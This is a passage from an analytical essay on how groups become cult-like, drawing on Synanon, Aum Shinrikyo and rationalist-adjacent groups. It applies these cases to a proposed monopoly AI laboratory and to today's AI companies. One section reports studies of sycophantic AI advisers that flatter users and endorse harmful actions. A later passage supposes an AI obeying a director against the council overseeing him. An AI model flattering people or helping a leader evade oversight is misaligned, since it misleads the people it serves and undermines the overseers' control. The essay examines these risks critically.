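Sacrifices also make it harder to leave. A member who has given away his savings and stopped seeing his friends has much less to return to. Lalich's main example is Heaven's Gate, an American group that expected a spaceship to take them to a higher level of existence. Members left their families, took new names and tried to eliminate their human emotions. Some had been waiting about 20 years when 39 people, including the remaining leader, killed themselves in March 1997.

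The group became stricter over time. In April 1976 its two leaders gathered their followers at a campground in Wyoming and imposed a detailed routine. Members had to report every twelve minutes to see whether the leaders needed anything, and the rules eventually specified the diameter of a pancake. The group quickly shrank by half or more. Lalich says the rules became more severe as sceptics left, because fewer people remained who might resist.

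Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a group can become cult-like in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). The name comes from physics, where a cloud of atoms gets colder as the fastest ones escape. After a scandal or a failed prediction, a group's moderates tend to leave first, which makes the average remaining member more extreme even if nobody has changed their mind.

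Suppose a group has ten members, one at each level of conviction from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. If the three least convinced leave, the average rises to 7. The member at level 4, whose doubts used to be unremarkable, is now the group's biggest doubter. If the others push her out too, the member at level 5 becomes the biggest doubter. Yudkowsky therefore advises groups not to expel a dissenter until well after it seems justified.

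His examples include the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, many of whom left after a scandal over her affair with a colleague. He also relies on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who predicted a great flood on 21 December 1954 and expected flying saucers to rescue her followers. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more committed and began seeking converts.

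That story is largely false, according to *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly, 2025), which draws on newly opened archives. The group had tried to win converts well before the date. Afterwards, Martin recanted and the group soon dissolved. The researchers also interfered. One posed as a spiritual authority, and others invented psychic messages. Researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the members, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. Later studies of failed prophecies generally did not find the burst of recruiting that Festinger's team described.

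Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruiting, because Martin and her closest followers became more committed to UFOs in general. He also thinks the wider theory of cognitive dissonance, about how people handle conflicts between their beliefs and the evidence, can still hold despite the book's flaws. But the book is no longer good evidence that a shock makes a group more fanatical. Kelly adds that researchers more easily notice groups that survive a failed prophecy than those that vanish.

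Yudkowsky's explanation doesn't depend on individuals becoming more fanatical, so Kelly's criticism doesn't necessarily refute it. It does depend on the remaining members staying together, which many groups fail to do. An authority might stay together even after a terrible mistake, because it would still have its budget, computers and legal monopoly.

### A leader or doctrine beyond question

Once the doubters have gone, the remaining members have less practice at disagreeing and more to lose if they do. The leader may not need to give orders. The leaders of Heaven's Gate often explained what they thought and told followers to decide for themselves, but everyone knew which decision would let them stay.

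A doctrine can have the same effect without a dominant leader. If the mission is to prevent extinction, almost any harm looks small in comparison. Suppose a director claims that a policy reduces the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that would save 8,000 lives on average, before counting future generations. An employee who objects that the policy harms a hundred people then appears to have miscalculated. The director's calculation is correct if the one-in-a-million estimate is right, but the director may have made that estimate up.

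In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that any group with an unusual goal will drift towards cultishness unless it constantly resists, even if its cause is good and its members are ordinary people. This is because loyalty to one's own group and admiration for its leaders are normal human tendencies. He compares the effort of resisting them to running an air conditioner in a hot climate. He also thinks people should ask how cultish a group is, and in what ways, instead of whether it is a cult.

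His title is too strong, since he doesn't count how many causes become cultish. One reader asked whether there are more ways for a group to be cultish than sane, and plenty of charities with unusual goals have remained ordinary workplaces for decades. The essay is more convincing as a warning that a good cause doesn't protect a group from becoming cultish.

### Synanon

Synanon shows how far a respected organisation can drift. Charles Dederich, a former alcoholic, founded it in California in 1958 to help people stop using heroin and other drugs. Residents lived together, worked for the organisation, and had to give up drugs and violence. They also played "the Game", a group session in which members harshly criticised one another and, in principle, a dishwasher could shout at a director. Journalists and politicians praised the programme, judges sent it offenders, and Columbia Pictures released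 a film about it in 1965.

At first, Synanon's residents were supposed to recover and leave. In the late 1960s Dederich decided that addicts could never safely return to ordinary life, so a temporary treatment became a permanent community. People who had never been addicted moved in too, and many gave Synanon their property. In the mid-1970s Synanon declared itself a religion.

Dederich's demands grew. In 1970 he stopped smoking and banned it for everyone, and some members left. Later, members shaved their heads. In 1977 he pressed pregnant women to have abortions and the men to have vasectomies, though he didn't have one himself. After his wife died that year and he chose a new partner, he told married couples to separate and find new partners. Hundreds of people obeyed. By then, most of those who would have objected most strongly had left, and those who remained often had no home, savings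 or job elsewhere.

Dederich also abandoned the rule against violence. In 1973 he poured root beer over a woman's head during a Game, and staff later began hitting teenagers in their care. Synanon bought guns and trained a security force called the Imperial Marines. Members beat up people who had left or who helped runaways. In October 1978 two members put a rattlesnake in the mailbox of Paul Morantz, a lawyer who had just won $300,000 from Synanon for former residents. They had removed its rattle so he would have no warning. It bit him, but he survived.

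Outsiders could have stepped in several years earlier. Teenagers who ran away in the mid-1970s told neighbours about the beatings. But courts and probation officers needed somewhere to send addicts, and they had long treated Synanon as a success. Larger news organisations also became more cautious after the San Francisco Examiner's owner paid $600,000 in 1976 to settle a libel case with Synanon. A tiny local weekly, the Point Reyes Light, kept investigating and won a Pulitzer Prize in 1979.

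Dederich pleaded no contest to conspiracy to commit murder in 1980 and received probation, on condition that he stop running Synanon. It lost its tax exemption and closed in 1991. Outsiders eventually stopped Synanon because it still needed courts, banks and tax officials to leave it alone.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo's mission was much closer to preventing human extinction. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, began with a yoga class in Tokyo in 1984. He predicted a nuclear war but at first taught that he could avert it by training enough spiritually advanced followers. The most committed gave Aum all their property, cut contact with their families and lived in its communes, where they slept little and ate badly. By 1995 more than 1,000 people lived this way, and Aum had about 10,000 followers in Japan.

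Some members of Aum Shinrikyo had excellent scientific training. Hideo Murai had studied astrophysics, Seiichi Endo virology and Masami Tsuchiya organic chemistry, and Ikuo Hayashi was a heart surgeon. Aum offered young scientists a cosmic purpose, as well as laboratories and money they would have waited years to get at a university. Their education helped them carry out the plans of Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, but did not make them doubt him.

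In 1988 a follower died during a harsh training exercise, and the leaders secretly burned the body to avoid a scandal. The killing began in early 1989, when they murdered a member who knew about the death and wanted to leave. Asahara taught that killing someone could be merciful because it stopped the victim from accumulating more bad karma. In November 1989 his followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for members' families, along with his wife and baby son.

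Asahara and 24 followers ran for parliament in February 1990, and all lost badly. He increasingly taught that most people were beyond saving and that only Aum would survive the coming war. Aum's scientists tried and failed to make biological weapons, then turned to the nerve gas sarin. They built a factory meant to produce about 70 tonnes of it, but the factory never worked properly.

In 1994 Aum organised itself like a state, with ministries modelled on Japan's. Murai ran science and technology, Endo health and welfare, and others ran intelligence, construction and finance. Aum was preparing to govern after the catastrophe. Most ordinary followers didn't know about the weapons.

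On 27 June 1994 Aum members released sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges hearing a case against the group. Eight people died, one of them years later. On 20 March 1995 five members punctured bags of sarin on Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The sarin was impure because Aum had made it in a hurry. Purer sarin would have killed many more people. Japan executed Asahara and 12 followers in 2018.

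Police had several chances to prevent this. They found an Aum badge in the Sakamotos' flat in 1989. A few months later, one of the murderers fled Aum and anonymously sent a map showing where the baby's body was, but a search didn't find it. In July 1994 people living near Aum's main site complained of foul fumes, and that autumn police found sarin residue in the soil there. They planned a large raid for 22 March 1995. Aum's leaders expected a raid and attacked the subway two days earlier.

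The police hesitated partly because Aum was a registered religion, and Japan's persecution of religious groups before 1945 had made officials cautious. Aum also accused its critics of persecution and sued them. Local police forces each had part of the evidence and didn't combine it well. After the Matsumoto attack, investigators focused on an innocent resident who had reported the gas and whose wife was gravely ill from it. Making sarin was not yet a specific crime in Japan.

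In both cases, the clearest warnings came from people who had left or were trying to leave. An authority over superintelligence could have the same problem with weaker outside checks, because governments might depend on its medicines and defences, and it might learn of a planned raid long before the police were ready.

### What MAGIC's rules would do to its staff

Hausenloy and colleagues want strict rules for the scientists at MAGIC, their proposed laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. The site would be physically isolated. Staff would do compartmentalized work and accept "lifestyle monitoring", which at some nuclear facilities covers scientists' finances, psychological fitness and personal connections. Anyone who revealed secrets could go to prison, and former staff could not work on similar projects.

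Each rule has a good reason. A spy could blackmail a researcher with gambling debts, and one stolen model might be enough to start a rival project. But the rules would also recreate several steps of the mechanism, even if nobody intended it.

At an isolated site, most of a scientist's friends would soon be colleagues. Monitoring could discourage her from keeping other friends, since she might be questioned at her next security review about an old friend who worked for a foreign company. She couldn't explain to her family why she was worried about work. Because the work would be compartmentalized, she might not be able to ask colleagues whether they were worried too.

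Leaving would be hard even without the non-compete clause, because MAGIC would be the only place where anyone could legally do this work. A researcher who resigned at 35 might have to give up her profession. People with other interests and good alternatives would be more likely to refuse the job or leave early, so the staff would gradually become more committed and more dependent.

To become a cult, MAGIC would still need a leader or doctrine that nobody could question, and Hausenloy and colleagues propose neither. They even suggest that researchers might not need to move to a single site. But MAGIC's purpose is to prevent a global catastrophe, so its staff could easily come to see criticism of the laboratory as a threat to humanity.

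Some changes would reduce the danger without revealing how to build the AI. The laboratory could be in a large city, where scientists would have neighbours and clubs unconnected to their work. Member states could pay former staff a full salary while the non-compete clause lasted, and let them inspect other laboratories or teach. Staff could have security-cleared doctors, lawyers and counsellors whom the director couldn't dismiss. The secrecy rules could cover technical details but not bullying, working hours or how managers treat dissent.

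Scientists could also spend every third or fourth year in an outside job. This would interrupt their research and create some risk of leaks. But outsiders would regularly see whether the scientists had changed, and the scientists would remember that they could live without the laboratory.

### AI advisers that agree too readily

A leader with loyal staff may still hear bad news from an independent adviser, but an AI in that role might flatter him instead. Developers often train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users noticed that it praised even terrible ideas. The company said the model had also validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

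Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or harming others. In experiments with about 1,600 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the flattering AI as better and trusted it more.

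Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found something similar for political opinions in experiments with more than 3,000 people. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, people held more extreme views with greater confidence. A chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect, but people enjoyed it less and thought it was biased, while they thought the agreeable one was unbiased.

A leader might therefore reject the AI that would help him most. These experiments involved brief conversations between ordinary people and 2025 models, so they don't show how a newer system would affect a director over ten years. The director might also get frank advice from colleagues. But if the moderates had already left and the remaining staff used the same agreeable AI as the director, they could all become more confident and take their agreement as evidence that they were right.

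AI could also make a group less cult-like. An AI adviser trained to look for flaws wouldn't risk a job or friendships by disagreeing, as a staff member might. It could write the strongest case against every major decision and tell new employees which objections former staff had raised. The director shouldn't control its settings, because he might make it more agreeable. An outside body could control them instead, and occasionally give the AI a deliberately bad plan to check that it still objects.

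### Secret agencies that did not become cults

Many secret organisations have isolated their staff, demanded a lot from them and remained fairly normal. About 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, near the end of the Second World War. Most went home afterwards and kept its secrets for decades. Submarine crews spend months cut off from their families, and intelligence agencies monitor employees' finances and foreign contacts. If secrecy and sacrifice usually produced cults, cults would be far more common. Synanon and Aum, like Venice and the Soviet party, can't show how often groups go wrong.

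Secrecy weakened dissent in the Manhattan Project but did not eliminate it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb, and had to hide his reasons from his colleagues. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering it a chance to surrender, but Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, refused to let the petition circulate there.

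Secret agencies can also do terrible things without becoming cults. Ordinary bureaucratic secrecy was enough for the CIA to give LSD to people who didn't know they were taking it. This was part of MK-ULTRA, a programme to develop mind control, which the CIA ran partly because it believed its own propaganda about Communist brainwashing, according to Introvigne.

Some agencies encourage disagreement. A reader of *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* cited the 2007 American intelligence report on Iran's nuclear programme. Its managers had stopped pushing analysts towards unanimity and set up "red teams" to look for weaknesses in the conclusions. An authority could do the same, and also reward people for finding errors.

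These examples are good evidence that MAGIC's staff rules alone would not create a cult. But the agencies had protections that a single authority might lack. Governments could replace the agencies' leaders, staff could find similar work elsewhere, and the wartime projects served a war that everyone expected to end. The people running an authority over superintelligence might have no superior, employ everyone in their field, and believe that the danger would last as long as humanity did.

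## Signs of closure in today's AI organisations and movements

An authority over superintelligence would need people who understand advanced AI. Most of them work for a few companies or belong to a fairly small movement concerned with AI safety. Some critics say these people already form a closed group that shares a doctrine and ignores outsiders. If so, an authority staffed by them might be closed from the start, even if its charter required openness.

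The most lurid evidence comes from small groups on the edge of the rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's online essays on how to think better. This community overlaps with the AI safety movement, because many rationalists expect advanced AI to cause human extinction unless somebody prevents it. Brennan interviewed ten people connected with these groups for the 2025 essay *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* Brennan is also a rationalist, and the interviewees included Brennan's former partners and clients. They probably spoke more freely to a friend, but Brennan may also judge the community more kindly than an outsider would.

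### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, an organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area, tried to develop a complete theory of psychology. Its researchers drew charts of people's goals and beliefs and practised "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they really believed. According to Brennan, someone who reported not loving their partner might end the relationship, even if the feeling was only a passing irritation.

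Some researchers at Leverage came to think that mental processes could spread between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor, but many later took the occult literally. Even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually broke into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

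Brennan's interviewees didn't blame any one leader. The researchers lived together and mostly dated one another, and Leverage handled their meals, transport and even their post. Each research group kept its work secret from the others. Some groups stayed fairly normal, including one developing a cryptocurrency, but their members couldn't see what was happening in the rest. MAGIC's scientists would also work in separate compartments, and members of a well-functioning team might be just as unaware that another team had become dysfunctional.

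Former members disagree about how bad Leverage was. In 2021 Zoe Curzi described group sessions, often hours long, in which members tried to find and remove a demon that a rival group had supposedly planted in them. Rationalists debated her account at length in *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*. Another former member thought the secrecy rules were sensible, and had discussed the research with two partners outside Leverage and seen an outside counsellor. Both accounts could be accurate, because life at Leverage depended heavily on which group someone joined. Leverage later offered to reimburse staff for therapy.

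A reader who discussed Curzi's account in *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* was alarmed by her report that people who left had to sign an unofficial agreement not to speak badly of the organisation. The reader wanted to see the wording, because an agreement that banned only criticism would make Leverage look better than it was.

### The Zizians

The Zizians are a much smaller and more violent group around Jack LaSota, who goes by "Ziz". Newsday describes the members as young, highly intelligent computer scientists who appear to share radical beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI. Police and reporters have linked the group to six deaths.

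In 2022 members of the Zizian group allegedly attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in California, and one of them, Emma Borhanian, died. On the last night of that year, the parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot in their Pennsylvania home. In January 2025 Lind was killed, allegedly to stop him from testifying about the earlier attack, according to PBS News Hour's *A timeline of cultlike 'Zizian' group tied to killing*. A few days later a border agent, David Maland, and a Zizian, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout in Vermont.

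Courts have established little of this so far. In June 2026, prosecutors charged Zajko with murdering her parents but admitted that they had no "smoking gun", according to VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026). She has denied killing them. Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty to murdering Maland. In November, Fenton's *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (2026) reported that LaSota plans to represent herself against a federal gun charge.

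Brennan found no former Zizians to interview, so any account of life inside the group is partly guesswork. Brennan's interviewees nonetheless thought the members' beliefs mattered more than pressure from a leader. For years the Zizians had defended an unusual version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate. Maximilian Snyder, whom prosecutors charged with killing Lind, seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. If so, a dangerous doctrine can spread without the isolation and daily control that Synanon and Aum relied on.

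This case is very weak evidence about the people who might staff an authority. News reports name only nine alleged members, including the two who died. The group had also turned against the mainstream of the movement. In 2019 police arrested LaSota and others during a protest at an event run by a rationalist organisation.

### Why most rationalists were unaffected

Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen groups with very strange beliefs, says some of these groups caused no harm, and considers the wider community remarkably functional. The healthy groups spent their time on things that could visibly succeed or fail. Members of Benton House, a shared home for young rationalists, learned to drive, wrote blog posts and got programming jobs. One of them, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, believing that the future of the universe depended on him getting out of bed. He learned useful skills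 and now works as a programmer.

The unhealthy groups spent much of their time discussing psychology and one another. Some had tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip was a betrayal. Without an outside goal, members had no way to notice that their theories were wrong. Many also had no savings, home or friends to fall back on, which made it harder to object or leave.

Rationalists admire people who "take ideas seriously" by acting on everything their beliefs imply. This can go badly wrong if the reasoning is long. If an argument has ten steps and each is 90% likely to be right given the ones before it, there is only about a 35% chance that all ten are right (0.9¹⁰). Brennan advises people to be especially suspicious when a long argument concludes that they should hurt someone or that nothing else matters.

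Brennan also describes how the leader of Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival, dealt with followers who objected to his behaviour. He would ask several others what they thought, and if three said he was wrong and one agreed with him, he sent that one to talk to the objector. If each of four people had an independent 30% chance of agreeing with him, he would find at least one supporter 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The director of an authority could do the same with four advisers, or by asking an AI the same question in four ways.

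Brennan's explanation is plausible, but it comes from ten interviews with people who mostly knew how the groups had ended. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups are no more dysfunctional than others, just more interesting to read about. Nobody has counted the healthy groups, so the proportion that are dysfunctional is unknown.

By Brennan's standard, AI companies should be fairly safe, because their staff find out every day whether their models work. But staff get much less feedback on whether their plans for superintelligence are wise, so beliefs about those plans could drift far from reality in an otherwise normal workplace.

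### The OpenAI board crisis

The best-known test of oversight at an AI company came in November 2023. A non-profit board then controlled OpenAI and had a duty to benefit humanity rather than investors. The directors chose their own successors, as a closed group does, but several were independent of the company and willing to criticise it.

On 17 November four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them but giving no examples. The other two directors were Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision just before the public did.

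Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. They included Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman. Within five days, Altman had returned and three of those four directors had left the board.

O'Sullivan concludes that the crisis "was never about saving humanity; it was about profit". Money certainly mattered, because employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that chance at risk. But some may have signed the letter because they trusted Altman, because the board wouldn't explain itself, or because all their colleagues were signing. The letter is consistent with any of these motives, so it doesn't show that the staff put a leader or their shares above the mission.

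The crisis is better evidence of the limits of formal power. The board could legally dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and Microsoft's computers. It also depended on Altman for information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

In March 2024 a law firm's review found that the old board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman rejoined the board. In October 2025 the company became a public benefit corporation, which has to consider a stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit still appoints the company's directors, but the restructuring left it with about 26% of the shares and removed the limit on investors' profits.

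At first, all but one of the directors of OpenAI's non-profit also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. However, before letting OpenAI restructure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made it accept conditions, including that a safety committee of the non-profit could stop the release of a model. Nobody has tested whether the committee could do this against the wishes of staff and investors.

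### Leaving and speaking out

The strongest evidence of closure at a large AI company comes from OpenAI's former exit agreements. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. They also couldn't reveal that they had made this promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster, refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth.

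Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept his shares. Two months later Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had also put non-disparagement terms in some agreements. He promised not to enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Both companies gave way quickly once people complained in public.

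Since then, former employees have criticised OpenAI quite freely. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a court to let them argue against the company's plans to restructure. That October Steven Adler, who had led some of OpenAI's safety work, wrote in The New York Times that people shouldn't simply trust the company's claims about protecting users' mental health. In February 2026 the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned and explained in the same newspaper that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT.

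Dissent inside a company is harder to see. In December 2025 Wired reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after telling colleagues that its economic research was turning into advocacy. An economist who shared his worry but stayed might never appear in the news. The public cases therefore show that people can leave and speak out, but not how many keep quiet to protect their jobs.

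A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some AI employees who raise concerns. Large AI developers must provide an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and may not punish covered employees who take such concerns to the authorities. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who accidentally discovered a secret loyalty in a model might have to rely on weaker general laws.

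### What cultural critics claim

Several essays criticise the culture of the AI world more broadly. The most discussed is *The Possessed Machines* (2026), whose anonymous author claims to have worked at an AI company. It compares AI researchers to the revolutionaries in Dostoevsky's novel *Demons*, who cause a disaster while believing they are improving the world.

The author calls the staff of the leading companies a "uniparty". They move between employers, share houses and date one another, so they have a common culture, though the official competition between their companies hides it. According to the author, it would mark someone as an outsider to think, for example, that AI development should stop entirely, that the people now building AI are the wrong ones to decide its future, or that ordinary politics might govern it better.

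*Problems with "The Possessed Machines"*, a reply on a rationalist forum, gives several reasons to doubt the essay author's testimony. Nothing in the essay requires inside knowledge, and the author has offered no proof of having worked at an AI company. Much of the prose seems to come from an AI. After readers noticed, a statement appeared on the website saying that an AI had rewritten a handwritten text sentence by sentence to hide the author's style. The critic doesn't believe it, partly because "genuine" or "genuinely" appears in the essay about once every 550 words.

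The critic also complains that the author condemns ideas without refuting them. One target is the "pivotal act", such as using an aligned AI to stop everyone else from developing AI. The author calls this conclusion "monstrous" and says a hidden premise must be wrong, but never identifies it. A reader replied that people can know a proof that 1 equals 0 contains a mistake before they find it. This is a fair point, but here the alternative might be human extinction, which is also monstrous. Disgust at the conclusion is a reason to re-examine the argument, but it can't settle which outcome is worse.

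People from AI companies who discussed the essay gave it mixed support. One agreed that companies share a lot of culture and information, but said that safety researchers and those who make AI more capable mostly go to different parties. This person had met resistance when arguing for slower progress, but considered it ordinary disagreement. Another said they would probably press a button that stopped AI development for ten years. A former OpenAI employee thought the essay's description was fairly accurate for the companies but wrong for much of the independent safety movement. These are only a few volunteers on one forum, but most gave their names, so their testimony is somewhat easier to check than the essay's.

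O'Sullivan thinks that AI executives' warnings about superintelligence are a bid for power and that safety teams provide "moral cover" for rapid development. He gives some evidence of a network. Supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through careful calculation, have funded AI safety research and encouraged people to take jobs in both AI companies and government. These ties could make cultural capture of regulators easier.

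O'Sullivan's claims about motives are much weaker, because an executive who sincerely feared superintelligence could give the same speech as one who wanted to avoid regulation. Some of the most alarmed people also want policies that would ruin the companies. Scher and colleagues, for example, would ban training models much smaller than those the companies now sell. O'Sullivan's theory may explain why companies like some warnings about extinction, but it doesn't explain why people make such warnings when they lose money by doing so.

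Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* attacks the idea that one coherent agent could control the future forever, which it presents as a sincere belief of the AI safety movement. The essay argues that minds and governments stay united mainly while they face outside resistance. A world ruler would have no external enemy, so its army, industries and data centres would begin to compete with one another. The ruler's values would also become outdated as it changed the world.

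The essay supports this with mathematical results, such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which limit what a formal system can prove about itself. It also cites the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's failure to design an AI whose goals would provably stay the same as it improved itself. Both are reasons to doubt that anyone could guarantee permanent stability, but they don't show that a regime would collapse within a thousand years, since a ruler can hold power without proving that he always will.

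Palladium barely covers how AI staff behave, but its history of the movement is slight evidence against closure. Yudkowsky, the movement's best-known thinker, began by wanting superintelligence as soon as possible, reversed his view in about 2003, and later gave up on his institute's original research programme. He abandoned these plans publicly, which suggests the movement does not treat them as sacred, although he may have replaced one strong conviction with another.

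### Which openings a single authority would close

This evidence only weakly suggests that the people likely to staff an authority already form a closed group. It supports the more modest claim that many of them share assumptions and that their formal overseers have trouble controlling them, but even that support comes mostly from OpenAI, which has had more public disputes than its competitors.

Competition gives employees somewhere else to go. Anthropic was founded by several people who left OpenAI in disagreement. The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees stayed for at least two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI. It also found that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic's were to move to OpenAI. Movement between companies makes it harder for any one of them to trap its staff, but the "uniparty" theory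 also predicts such movement. A better test of that theory would be how many people join from other fields or leave AI altogether.

Competition also gives outsiders more information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results, including the faults they found. Researchers at both companies publish papers that outsiders can criticise, although the companies keep their most valuable methods secret.

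MAGIC would remove most of these openings, because it would be secret and the only lawful employer in the field. Someone in Kokotajlo's position could still refuse to sign an agreement, but might not be able to tell a journalist why. The Intelsat plan would also have strict secrecy, though its nine governments might at least quarrel. If Palladium is right, factions would form inside any authority, but the public might not learn of their disputes until one side had won.

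A monopoly might have helped OpenAI's board. The company's employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft would hire them, but MAGIC's scientists would have no such offer. A council that dismissed MAGIC's director would therefore be in a stronger position than OpenAI's board was, as long as the director still needed those scientists. If the AI could do their work and obeyed the director, the council could fail to remove the director even with every human employee's support.

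Unlike MAGIC, the 2025 draft agreement would protect whistleblowers who expose violations of the ban. But that protection might not cover an inspector who accused the Executive Council of abusing its power, and the two countries running the Council would be the hardest for the inspector to hide from.
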